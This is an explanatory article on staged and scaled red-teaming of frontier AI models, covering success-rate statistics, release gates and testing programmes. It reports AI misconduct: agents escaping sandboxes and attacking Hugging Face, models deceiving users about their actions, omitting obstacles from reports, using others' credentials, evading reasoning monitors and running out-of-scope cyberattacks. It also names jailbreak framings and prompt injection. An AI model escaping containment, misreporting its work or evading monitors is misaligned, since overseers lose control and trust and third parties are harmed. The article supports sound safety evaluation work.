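# Staged and scaled red-teaming of frontier AI models before deployment

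## What is red-teaming, and what do "staged" and "scaled" mean?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking an AI model to find harmful or unintended behaviour. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, red-team them before release, using both their own staff and outsiders. They use the findings to fix the model and to decide who may have access to it. They do some of this testing in small steps, on successive versions of a model, and some in one large campaign, with hundreds of people or a program that sends attacks by the hundred thousand. The small tests are cheaper, so it matters how well they predict what a large campaign, or the public, will find later.

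Red-teaming is older than computing. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) traces it to warfare and religion, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) likens military red teams to the devil's advocate, whose task was to find flaws in a nominee's candidacy. As early as the 1960s, the US military used the term "red team" for the group that represented the Soviet Union against a blue team that represented the United States. Computer-security specialists adopted the term for people who think like an intruder, and AI developers took it from them. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), published a few months before ChatGPT appeared, reported a study at the AI company Anthropic in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on language models. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted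 the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time (*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025).

Definitions of red-teaming still differ. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that speaks for the large developers, defines it in *What is Red Teaming?* as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" and counts dangerous capabilities among the things to look for. Ganguli and colleagues also include the repairs that follow an attack. A US executive order, since rescinded, described dedicated teams using adversarial methods. Feffer and colleagues objected that this did not specify which risks such teams can catch, who should be on them or what they should report. The standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a project on AI red-teaming in April 2025, and its scope begins with definitions and terminology, according to ISS's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*.

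Benchmarks are easy to confuse with red-teaming. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions* defines a benchmark as a publicly available collection of datasets and performance metrics. Every model gets the same questions, whereas a red-teamer reads the answer and changes the next question. This difference can change the result. Anthropic found, using a fixed set of prompts, that giving a language model a few examples of helpful and harmless conversation made it markedly less toxic. When Ganguli and colleagues later had people attack the same kind of model, they saw no discernible improvement over a plain one. They suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial.

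Red-teaming of safeguards also differs from capability testing. A capability test measures what a model can do when it does not refuse requests, while red-teaming of safeguards tests whether someone can make the model do what its developer has forbidden. The two can overlap. In 2023 Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts to learn how far its model could help someone who wanted to cause biological harm, and it taught the experts to jailbreak the model for that purpose.

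### The basic terms, with an example

Suppose a company offers a chatbot that must not explain how to break into a house. A tester asks outright, and the model declines. The tester then asks for a scene from a crime novel in which a burglar describes his work in detail, and gets usable instructions. The second request is a *jailbreak*, an input that gets past the model's safeguards. If the same framing also produces forged prescriptions, phishing emails and whatever else the company forbids, it is a *universal jailbreak*. *Safeguards* include training the model to refuse, filters on questions and answers, monitoring that flags suspicious accounts, and controls that let the company suspend them.

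As the company continues training its chatbot, it saves copies called *checkpoints*. A jailbreak may work on one checkpoint and fail on another. If the company gives the chatbot a browser and a payment card, it becomes an *agent*, a model that acts through tools over many steps. Testers then have to check whether it will order lock picks, as well as whether it will explain how to use them.

An *attempt* is one try at making the model fail, by a person or a program, and the *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose five testers each hold four conversations with the chatbot, and three of the twenty conversations, two of them by the same tester, end in usable instructions. The attack success rate is 15% if each conversation counts as an attempt, but 40% if each tester does, because two of the five testers succeeded. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know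 what counted as an attempt to interpret the rate.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises a published comparison that makes this mistake. Two automated attacks on the same Llama 2 chat model had reported success rates of 31% and 89%. The experimenters sampled one answer per forbidden request for the weaker attack, but 392 for the stronger (eight under each of 49 settings), and scored only the most promising of those. The gap may therefore have little to do with the attacks themselves. A language model picks its words partly at random, so each prompt has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model produces the unwanted behaviour when it answers that prompt once. If this chance is *p*, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *K* answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, that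 is 98%.

Red-teaming also requires a definition of a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. It then compared eight automated judges from this literature on the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models. Counting one answer per request as an attempt, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One judge rated the newer model as clearly more vulnerable, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Another rated the older model as more vulnerable, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A human annotator's labels gave the two models similar rates, 4.2% and 5.0%, but she was the only annotator and one of the paper's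 authors, so her labels are only a reference point.

People do not agree much better among themselves. In the Anthropic study, crowdworkers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful. Each attack was a whole conversation, usually of one to four turns, and the worker saw two candidate answers at every turn, which gave them two chances to catch a bad one. When three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with the original attacker on whether the attack had succeeded was 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

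### What can vary, and where "staged" and "scaled" come in

Two red-teaming exercises may have almost nothing in common but the name. They can differ in the number and skill of the testers, the number of attempts, the hours and computing power used, the checkpoint tested, and the safeguards around it. The checkpoint and safeguards matter as much as the size of the team. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains that testing an early model without mitigations can reveal risks from new capabilities, but would not necessarily test for gaps in the planned mitigations. The crowdworker study and four exercises that the Frontier Model Forum describes illustrate how much red-teaming varies.

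| Exercise | Attackers | Amount | Object of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Bing Chat | More than 20 in-house specialists, then more than 50 | An exploratory round, then weekly sprints | The raw GPT-4 model, then the product with mitigations |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 41 outside researchers and professionals | Several rounds | Early versions, and the model with mitigations still in development |
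| Google DeepMind, Gopher | Another language model | About 500,000 opening questions | A version of Gopher set up for dialogue |
| Anthropic, biosecurity | Biosecurity experts | More than 150 hours over six months | The model without the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 crowdworkers | 38,961 conversations | Twelve models: three sizes, each in four types |

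"Staged" and "scaled" are useful labels for two ways red-teaming exercises can grow, but they are not an established pair of terms. In the closest distinction in the literature, Feffer and colleagues separate organisations that ran a single round of red-teaming from those that used the results of early rounds to set priorities for later ones. OpenAI instead sorts its methods into manual, automated and mixed.

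*Staged testing* is red-teaming in successive steps, usually by small teams, where the model must pass each step before more people can use it. Access typically widens from a few testers to *internal deployment* (use by the developer's own staff) and then to the public, though developers arrange the steps differently. Outsiders may join at any point. An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator who works inside the company, with access to unreleased models and internal records. At release, the developer reports its tests in a *system card*. *Scaled testing* is red-teaming with many people, many attempts or much computing power in one large campaign, such as a public competition. A *probe* is a small test, with a few testers or a few hundred attempts.

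Staging therefore concerns the order of testing and scaling concerns its quantity, and one programme can have both. Microsoft's red-teaming of Bing Chat, its first product to use GPT-4, is a fair example. Specialists first explored the raw model and listed its risks. A larger group then attacked each week's priority features and risks with the mitigations switched on, and still found new risks. Microsoft used the examples they recorded as seeds for large datasets, so that it could measure the same problems at scale. The rounds came in order, but the Forum's account mentions no pass mark between them, so Microsoft may not have required the model to pass one round before starting the next.

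Red-teaming can also be scaled with hardly any staging. Feffer and colleagues count the crowdworker study among the single-round exercises, and its headline number somewhat overstates its breadth. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Anthropic paid per set of five conversations, and some workers responded by filling in a template. They asked for insulting terms for various groups, varying the initial letter, which explores very little even over a thousand attempts.

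### Three ways a small test can miss a failure

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that red-teaming has succeeded in finding vulnerabilities but that red teams sometimes miss them. A small test can miss a vulnerability because it rarely shows up, because the testers lack the skill to find it, or because the test conditions don't trigger it. These problems need different remedies, and making more attempts reliably solves only the problem of rarity.

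**The failure is rare.** If an attack prompt succeeds once in a hundred answers, a tester who draws twenty answers will see no failure about four times out of five. Averages can hide this kind of danger. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 forbidden requests to Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings, some of which made the choice of words more random, and drew 49 answers to each request under each setting. When they counted each answer as a separate attempt, the success rate stayed at about 20% under all but the most random settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 answers rose with randomness, because many requests that had almost no chance of success now had a small one. A tester who drew one answer per request would have judged most of these settings equally safe.

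**The failure needs a more skilled attacker.** Alongside the crowdworkers, Anthropic's staff attacked the models informally. They found that a model trained to be helpful and harmless would still play a malevolent character. When asked to enter "4chan mode", it produced the kind of abuse found on that web forum. Ganguli and colleagues report that successful attack types from this informal work were missing from the crowd's dataset of nearly 39,000 attacks. They also saw no worker ask for malicious code, although the models had learned from Python programs. The staff may have had more skill or only more familiarity with the model, but the crowd's numbers did not make up for either. Skill matters in judging answers too. Some workers asked for instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine, and the researchers did not know whether those workers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to tell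 a dangerous answer from nonsense.

**Some failures arise only in conditions that the test lacks.** Much red-teaming looks for a single message that breaks the model. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) points out that models hardened against such messages remain highly vulnerable to attacks that unfold over a conversation. *Reality Check* (2025) also describes weaknesses that may appear only after several interactions. Sending more single messages will not expose these failures, and neither will a skilled tester whose interface allows only one message per conversation.

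Agents widen the gap because a series of individually harmless steps can produce a harmful result. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a sensitive image may be safe to generate and save, and an email tool has many innocent uses, but sending that image to certain people does harm. The image generator and the email tool would each pass a test on their own. When several agents work together, they may also miscoordinate, or a hostile agent may try to steer the others. A tester who talks to a single chatbot can't observe these interactions, and the Singapore document singles out red-teaming in multi-agent settings as particularly difficult.

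## How do developers order their tests before a release?

Developers usually start testing a new model with very little access and give it more as the results come in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before a model moves to the next stage. Such a review is often called a gate.

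OpenAI uses different protections at each stage. During research it does not yet trust the model, so it relies on monitoring and on *sandboxes*, sealed computing environments that limit what the model can access. Once staff and customers use the model, OpenAI relies more on *alignment* (the model's tendency to act as its developers intend) and on filters and other controls around it.

### One release, step by step

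Testing starts before training has finished. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, OpenAI's researchers track how often their monitors flag misbehaviour across training steps. The results help them decide whether to continue, modify or pause the run, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. The company also uses "auditor agents", AI models with a large computing budget that keep altering a task until the tested model misbehaves. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials to finish a job, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

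At this stage, testers have broad access to a model that should itself have almost no access to anything outside the test. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" variants that lack the public version's guardrails, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. OpenAI keeps its frontier training runs off the live internet and red-teams the containment as well as the model, using teams of its strongest models to try to get online, break out of the sandbox or contact agents they are not supposed to reach. The company rebuilt this part of its systems after its agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

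The new enclosure also leaked. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's document, describes how an agent used the system that translates internet names into addresses to send a question to a public chatbot on 20 September. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A central switch now cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

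Next come tests with safeguards added. Internal teams set the first priorities, and outside red-teamers refine or widen them later. Testers attack the refusal training and the filters that the company means to ship, and developers use what they find to repair both. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) determines which safeguards a model needs and by when. It sets two capability levels:

- **High** means that a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys the model.
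- **Critical** means that a model opens a route to severe harm that has no precedent. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

The deadline for safeguards also depends on the type of risk. At OpenAI, a model rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, but needs safeguards against malicious users only before external release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends what level of protection is enough. Management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

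Internal deployment changes the model's access more abruptly than any other step, because the model leaves the sandbox and may now access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model evades restrictions and replays records of past programming work to see how it tends to behave. It also installs the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that the public will face, as 日本時事新聞 reports. Employees then test the model as they use it. In one case, an agent switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages and it treated the alerts as Slack messages.

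A model can also fail this step after passing the review. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had pulled back an unreleased model that had, among other things, ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them on GitHub. In a post on models that work for long stretches, OpenAI explains that it turned failures from internal use into adversarial tests and trained the model to remember instructions better. It also built a monitor that could pause a session, and tested it on a small set of replayed cases from internal use before redeploying the model.

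Limited outside access may begin before, during or after internal use. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 03* (2025), one developer reported completing all outside tests of situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence before broad internal deployment, while another reported letting outsiders finish their tests only afterwards. OpenAI now brings in third parties to test its most capable models before release, and has agreed to give embedded assessors access to checkpoints. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* notes that such evaluations inform the conditions of a release and the design of safeguards, so developers are often deciding who gets which version rather than simply whether to release.

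Before general release, OpenAI runs more alignment and safety tests, uses an automated system to attack its frontier models again, and publishes the results in a system card. It also reviews the alerts from internal deployment to check whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed. After release, the company looks for misuse across several accounts, which a filter on a single conversation cannot detect. It can still restrict or withdraw a model it hosts, but any user could already be trying to attack it.

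### Where Anthropic and Google DeepMind put their gates

The three companies started from similar plans. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that their early policies all provided for tests during training, before deployment and after it, and set conditions for halting if the protections proved insufficient.

At first, developers tied many of these tests to computing power. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for capability tests at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. In 2025, OpenAI observed that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A model could therefore become more dangerous without the doubling that would trigger a test.

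Google DeepMind's main requirement before external launch is a *safety case*, which the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework requires for any model that reaches a "critical capability level". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Google DeepMind extended the requirement to large-scale internal deployment of models that can speed up AI research. This ordering resembles OpenAI's, except that Google DeepMind requires the full argument only when a model reaches a specified level.

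Anthropic has moved furthest from requiring each model to pass a check before release. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, centres on a public roadmap of safety goals and on Risk Reports that the company publishes every few months. Anthropic still tests each model before release, but the new policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Regular reports have the advantage of covering models that stay in-house and changes made between launches. But they do not by themselves hold a model back until someone has approved it, which OpenAI's safety reviews are meant to do.

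The commitments also leave room for discretion. OpenAI's November account requires a review before each advance, but says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". OpenAI can follow both documents and still examine one model much more thoroughly than another.

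### Four phases for GPT-4o

The system card for GPT-4o, a speech-capable model that OpenAI released in 2024, describes four phases of testing. More than 100 people from outside the company took part between early March and late June of that year.

| Phase | Outside testers | Version they attacked | How they could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints still in development | Single exchanges in speech and text |
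| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Single exchanges and conversations, with images as input |
| 3 | 65 | Later checkpoints and release candidates with improved safeguards | Conversations, with images as input and output |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Live spoken conversations, with video, in the iPhone app |

The phases had 170 tester places in total, so some people probably took part more than once. The team and the range of failures it could observe both grew. The ten testers in the first phase had only single exchanges, so they could not find weaknesses that take several turns. Only the testers in the last phase used the product more or less as a customer would.

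Most of this work therefore covered versions the public never used. It was still useful because, according to an earlier OpenAI safety update, the company built tests from weaknesses in earlier checkpoints and ran them on later ones. A failure that ten people found in March could become a routine check in June. Testing and release also overlapped. OpenAI launched GPT-4o for text and images in May, while outsiders were still testing, and held back the new voice mode until later in the summer.

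In 2024, testing centred on the public launch, and testers mostly looked for things that users might make the model do. Developers now also have to consider what the model may do on its own while they are still building it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". This explains why OpenAI attacks its own sandboxes and why its new plans for outside assessors include work during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

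What counts as a pass has also changed. In 2024 OpenAI promised not to release a model rated above "Medium" risk until safeguards had brought the rating back down. It now rates a model's capabilities separately, then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under this scheme it has released models that reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Because the old rating took safeguards into account and the new one does not, a model rated "Critical" in 2026 would not necessarily have been rated a critical risk in 2024. But the public now depends much more on the safeguards, because the released models have the capabilities that the safeguards are meant to contain.

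### Staged testing is not staged release

Developers use staged testing to decide whether to give more people access to a model. In a *staged release*, they give the model, or parts of it, to successive groups and watch what happens. The two often go together, but a company can test carefully in stages and then release to everyone at once, or release in stages with very little red-teaming in between.

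GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, is the standard early example of staged release. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce misleading news and spam, so it first published only a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model with 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, the company shared larger versions with research partners and looked for signs of misuse.

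This delay allowed time to study the model, but each step was irreversible because anyone who had downloaded the parameters could keep them. The smaller versions were also imperfect evidence about the largest, since the worrying ability might have appeared only at full size.

Developers who host their models have more options, such as limiting who can use them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations for defensive security work and did not make it generally available. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but kept its most advanced cyber capabilities for vetted users, through a programme called Daybreak. It has since tightened this restricted access for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI planned to offer the least restricted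 cyber settings at launch only to a smaller, separately approved group.

Anthropic had to choose its customers well and keep everyone else out. OpenAI has to do this too, but it must also prevent the general public from unlocking abilities in the model they already use. A universal jailbreak would matter much more for OpenAI, because it could give an ordinary user some of the abilities that vetting was supposed to withhold. But OpenAI's approach also lets far more people use the model for ordinary work.

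*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment to include release to certain users and use for certain real-world tasks, which covers all of these arrangements. Showing that a model is safe with fifty vetted security teams therefore does little to show that it is safe with millions of unvetted users, so each widening of access needs its own argument, even if the model has not changed.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

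In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why. The new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, in that it was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

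This is good evidence that tests before release can stop a frontier model, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch despite having a strong competitor in the market. It is weaker evidence that a fixed pass mark works, because Jain described a decline from the previous model, not a score below a published threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as a normal business one, since the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a safety problem, so we can't infer from this case what OpenAI would do with a model that worried safety researchers but was popular with customers.

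The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. That sounds like a milder form of the dishonesty that had helped block its predecessor's release, yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra anyway. The difference may well have been large enough to justify the two decisions, but without a common threshold, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI held both models to the same standard or applied a lower one to GPT-6.2 Astra.

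OpenAI also said that it hoped to train the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra further and use it for later GPT-6 models. The failed test therefore stopped one version and sent its base model back to an earlier stage. This is a sensible use of staging, provided that OpenAI repeats the tests on the resulting models.

### What a gate takes for granted

A gate makes sense only if the stage before it can safely contain the test. Until recently developers could mostly assume this, because a chatbot in a laboratory could do little except write text. An agent, however, can do damage during the test meant to show whether it is dangerous. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the July escape was like a new aeroplane falling out of the sky on a test flight and hitting people who weren't even passengers. The pre-release review came too late for Hugging Face, because the model had,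 in a sense, reached the public before its release.

Research can involve larger set-ups than any customer would run, so the range of uses does not always widen steadily from one stage to the next. OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents working together on a mathematical problem, the Navier–Stokes equations. Training also produces huge numbers of actions that no person inspects one by one. A model may therefore face its most unusual conditions at the stage where it has been tested least, and a later review that concentrates on ordinary users would not necessarily cover them.

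Another assumption is that the model will behave the same way after the test as during it. Models increasingly recognise tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor. OpenAI compared behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use. The models that reasoned most about the purpose of their tests respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although one might expect models to behave better when they notice a test. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in practice.

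If that result holds more generally, a test can rank two models correctly while giving the wrong failure rate for both. Such a test would be fairly useful for a decision like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra, where OpenAI compared a candidate with the model before it. It would be much less useful for a rule such as "release only if the model oversteps its permissions in fewer than one task in a thousand". In some cases, a test could also underestimate the real failure rate.

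The benefit of adding gates also depends on whether their reviews miss faults for the same reason. Suppose a model has a serious fault and each of three reviews has a one-in-five chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, the fault gets through all three in one case out of 125 (0.2³ = 0.8%). But if the reviews miss it for the same reason, for example because the model recognises each one as a test, it gets through all three in one case out of five. A fourth review of the same kind would hardly help. OpenAI's combination of fixed tests, adversarial auditors and observation of real work is better than three versions of one test, because these methods have different weaknesses.

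The methods share some weaknesses. The internal stage relies on monitors that read a model's written reasoning and its actions, but in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning. If monitors missed misbehaviour, they would provide less protection during internal use and weaker evidence for OpenAI's next review. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that after the September escape, OpenAI proposed training guidelines under which developers would track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

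A gate also needs a standard set before the model reaches it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required the company to halt further development if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August 2026, OpenAI found that Astra might reach that level. It paused internal work on the model on 7 August, pending stricter security controls, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports. Later that month it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The pause was consistent with the rule's purpose, and a company that has just learned how its containment fails should update its requirements. Still, a standard written while a valuable model is on hold is open to pressures that would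 not have affected one written earlier.

### When the model changes after the test

Each test result applies to a specific version of a model and its safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that red-teaming captures risks at one moment and that those risks may change as models evolve. Staged testing makes this problem unavoidable because early tests are meant to find things to fix, and fixing them produces a different model.

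A fix made close to a release can make earlier test results out of date, as happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI found that Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had become easier to jailbreak, and adjusted the boundaries of what they would refuse. thezvi judges that this only partly solved the problem. Testers would have to attack the adjusted models to learn how well they resist, and might also want to check whether the models now refuse legitimate requests.

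Some test results stay valid longer than others. If a base model could already help a novice with a dangerous laboratory procedure, a little more training in politeness probably hasn't removed that knowledge, so the finding should stand until someone shows otherwise. A finding that a model lacks a capability is less durable, because further training or better tools may supply it. Results about behaviour are probably the least durable. Training aimed at one habit can alter another, and OpenAI's attempt to make a model remember instructions better was intended to change how it behaved over long tasks. The safest practice is to keep acting on earlier warnings while treating earlier reassuring results as provisional.

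Repeating the whole programme after every adjustment would be slow, especially when new models arrive within weeks of each other. OpenAI's framework therefore combines quick tests on each new version with occasional deeper examinations that check whether the quick tests still work. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company may also reopen an earlier assessment when new data surfaces. Quick tests are good at catching known failures that return, so it makes sense to add red-teamers' findings to them. They are much worse at finding new failures, which is a reason to bring back human or automated attackers after a substantial change.

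OpenAI partly addresses the problem of comparing versions by taking real conversations, removing identifying details and having different models continue from the same point. For agents, another model simulates the tools' responses, so the company can rerun a task without touching real systems. This gives every version the same starting conditions and a more realistic range of tasks than a handwritten test. But the simulated responses are sometimes inconsistent, and a more capable model may notice. A newer model can therefore recognise an unchanged test that looked realistic to an older one.

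Developers should repeat tests when a model gets new tools or wider permissions, as well as after retraining. Even if the model itself hasn't changed, giving it access to a company's email or connecting it to a thousand copies of itself creates opportunities it lacked during its review.

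## What does it prove when a small test finds nothing?

When a developer repeats quick tests on every new version of a model, testers will often make a few hundred attempts to cause a failure without success. This result puts an upper limit on how often the failure happens, but it cannot show that the failure never happens. The limit depends mainly on the number of attempts.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

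Suppose each attempt has the same probability *p* of producing a failure, independently of the others. Each attempt then produces no failure with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that *n* attempts all produce no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians usually choose the rate at which a test would have only a 5% chance of finding no failures, which means solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three". The rule slightly overstates the bound for very small tests; after ten attempts with no failures, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

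A model may still fail 1% of the time after 300 attempts with no failures. A test of this size is close to useless for rarer failures.

| True failure rate | Chance that 300 attempts miss it | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Practically zero | 29 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
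| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | About 300,000 | 10 |

A test of 1,000 attempts would miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 attempts about 99% of the time. Yet a popular product can have a million uses, which would produce about ten such failures. A cleverer method than counting might be able to forecast them from a small sample, but that is a separate question.

The 95% bound means that a model with a higher rate would have passed the test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies below the bound. How confident a tester should be after the test also depends on what they believed before it. For example, a tester might think it equally likely that a model has a certain fault, which would show up in 1% of attempts, or doesn't have it at all. By Bayes' rule, 100 clean attempts lower the probability of the fault from 50% to 27%, and 300 lower it to about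 5%. If the fault would show up only once in 100,000 attempts, 1,000 clean attempts lower the probability only from 50% to 49.7%.

### Two tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models through hacking exercises on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. In each run, an agent worked on the exercise from start to finish. AISI had deliberately given the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

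That is a failure rate of 8.2%, which is high for behaviour of this kind, but ten runs with the same mix of models would still have produced no failures about 43% of the time ((112/122)^10).

The observed rate also differed widely between models. Nine of the ten affected runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, and the other came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35. At those rates, a ten-run probe would miss the behaviour about 10% of the time in Mythos 5 and 75% of the time in Sol. The other five models had no affected runs, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. Nine clean runs give an upper bound of 28% on a model's true rate, above the 21% observed in Mythos 5. The test is therefore weak evidence that any one of those five models was safer than Mythos 5.

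The July test also shows that a failure has to be noticed before anyone can count it. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on the 28th, when its general security monitoring raised an alert. Nobody had set up monitoring of the evaluation itself as it ran. If reviewers notice a failure with probability *d*, the chance of a clean report rises to (1 − *pd*)^*n*. If they notice half of all failures, 300 apparently clean attempts are consistent with a failure rate as high as 2%, instead of 1%. After the alert, AISI searched the full set of runs using automated scanning and expert reading. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

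AISI later tested for this behaviour directly, without a live internet connection, in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Language models simulated the whole exercise, so no action could reach a real system. The cyber filters were again off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one such attack, a tester would need 9 runs with Astra and 47 with Sol. A team that made 20 runs with each model would almost certainly see an attack from Astra, but would have a 27% chance of seeing none from Sol.

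GPT-5.5's result of zero attacks needs the same caution. The two percentages would fit 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol in 48 runs per model. If AISI did run each model 48 times, the upper bound on GPT-5.5's attack rate would be about 6%, roughly the rate observed in Sol. If GPT-5.5 and Sol were equally likely to attack, Sol would still make all three of their attacks about one time in eight. The results would therefore be weak evidence that GPT-5.5 was safer than Sol, but strong evidence that Astra was worse than both.

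These rates also depend on the instructions. AISI rewrote them to specify that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, and Help Net Security reports that Astra then completed such attacks only occasionally. Nine runs would then be too few to reliably detect them. AISI considers the test's main limitation to be that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. More runs of the same simulation would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not fix this problem.

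### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, like rolls of a die. Real attempts often share a target, an attacker or an environment, so the outcome of one helps predict the next.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides a malicious instruction in something an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to take control of the agent. The security firm Gray Swan collected attacks from an arena where thousands of expert red-teamers compete, selected those that worked on several models, and measured how often an attacker succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred.

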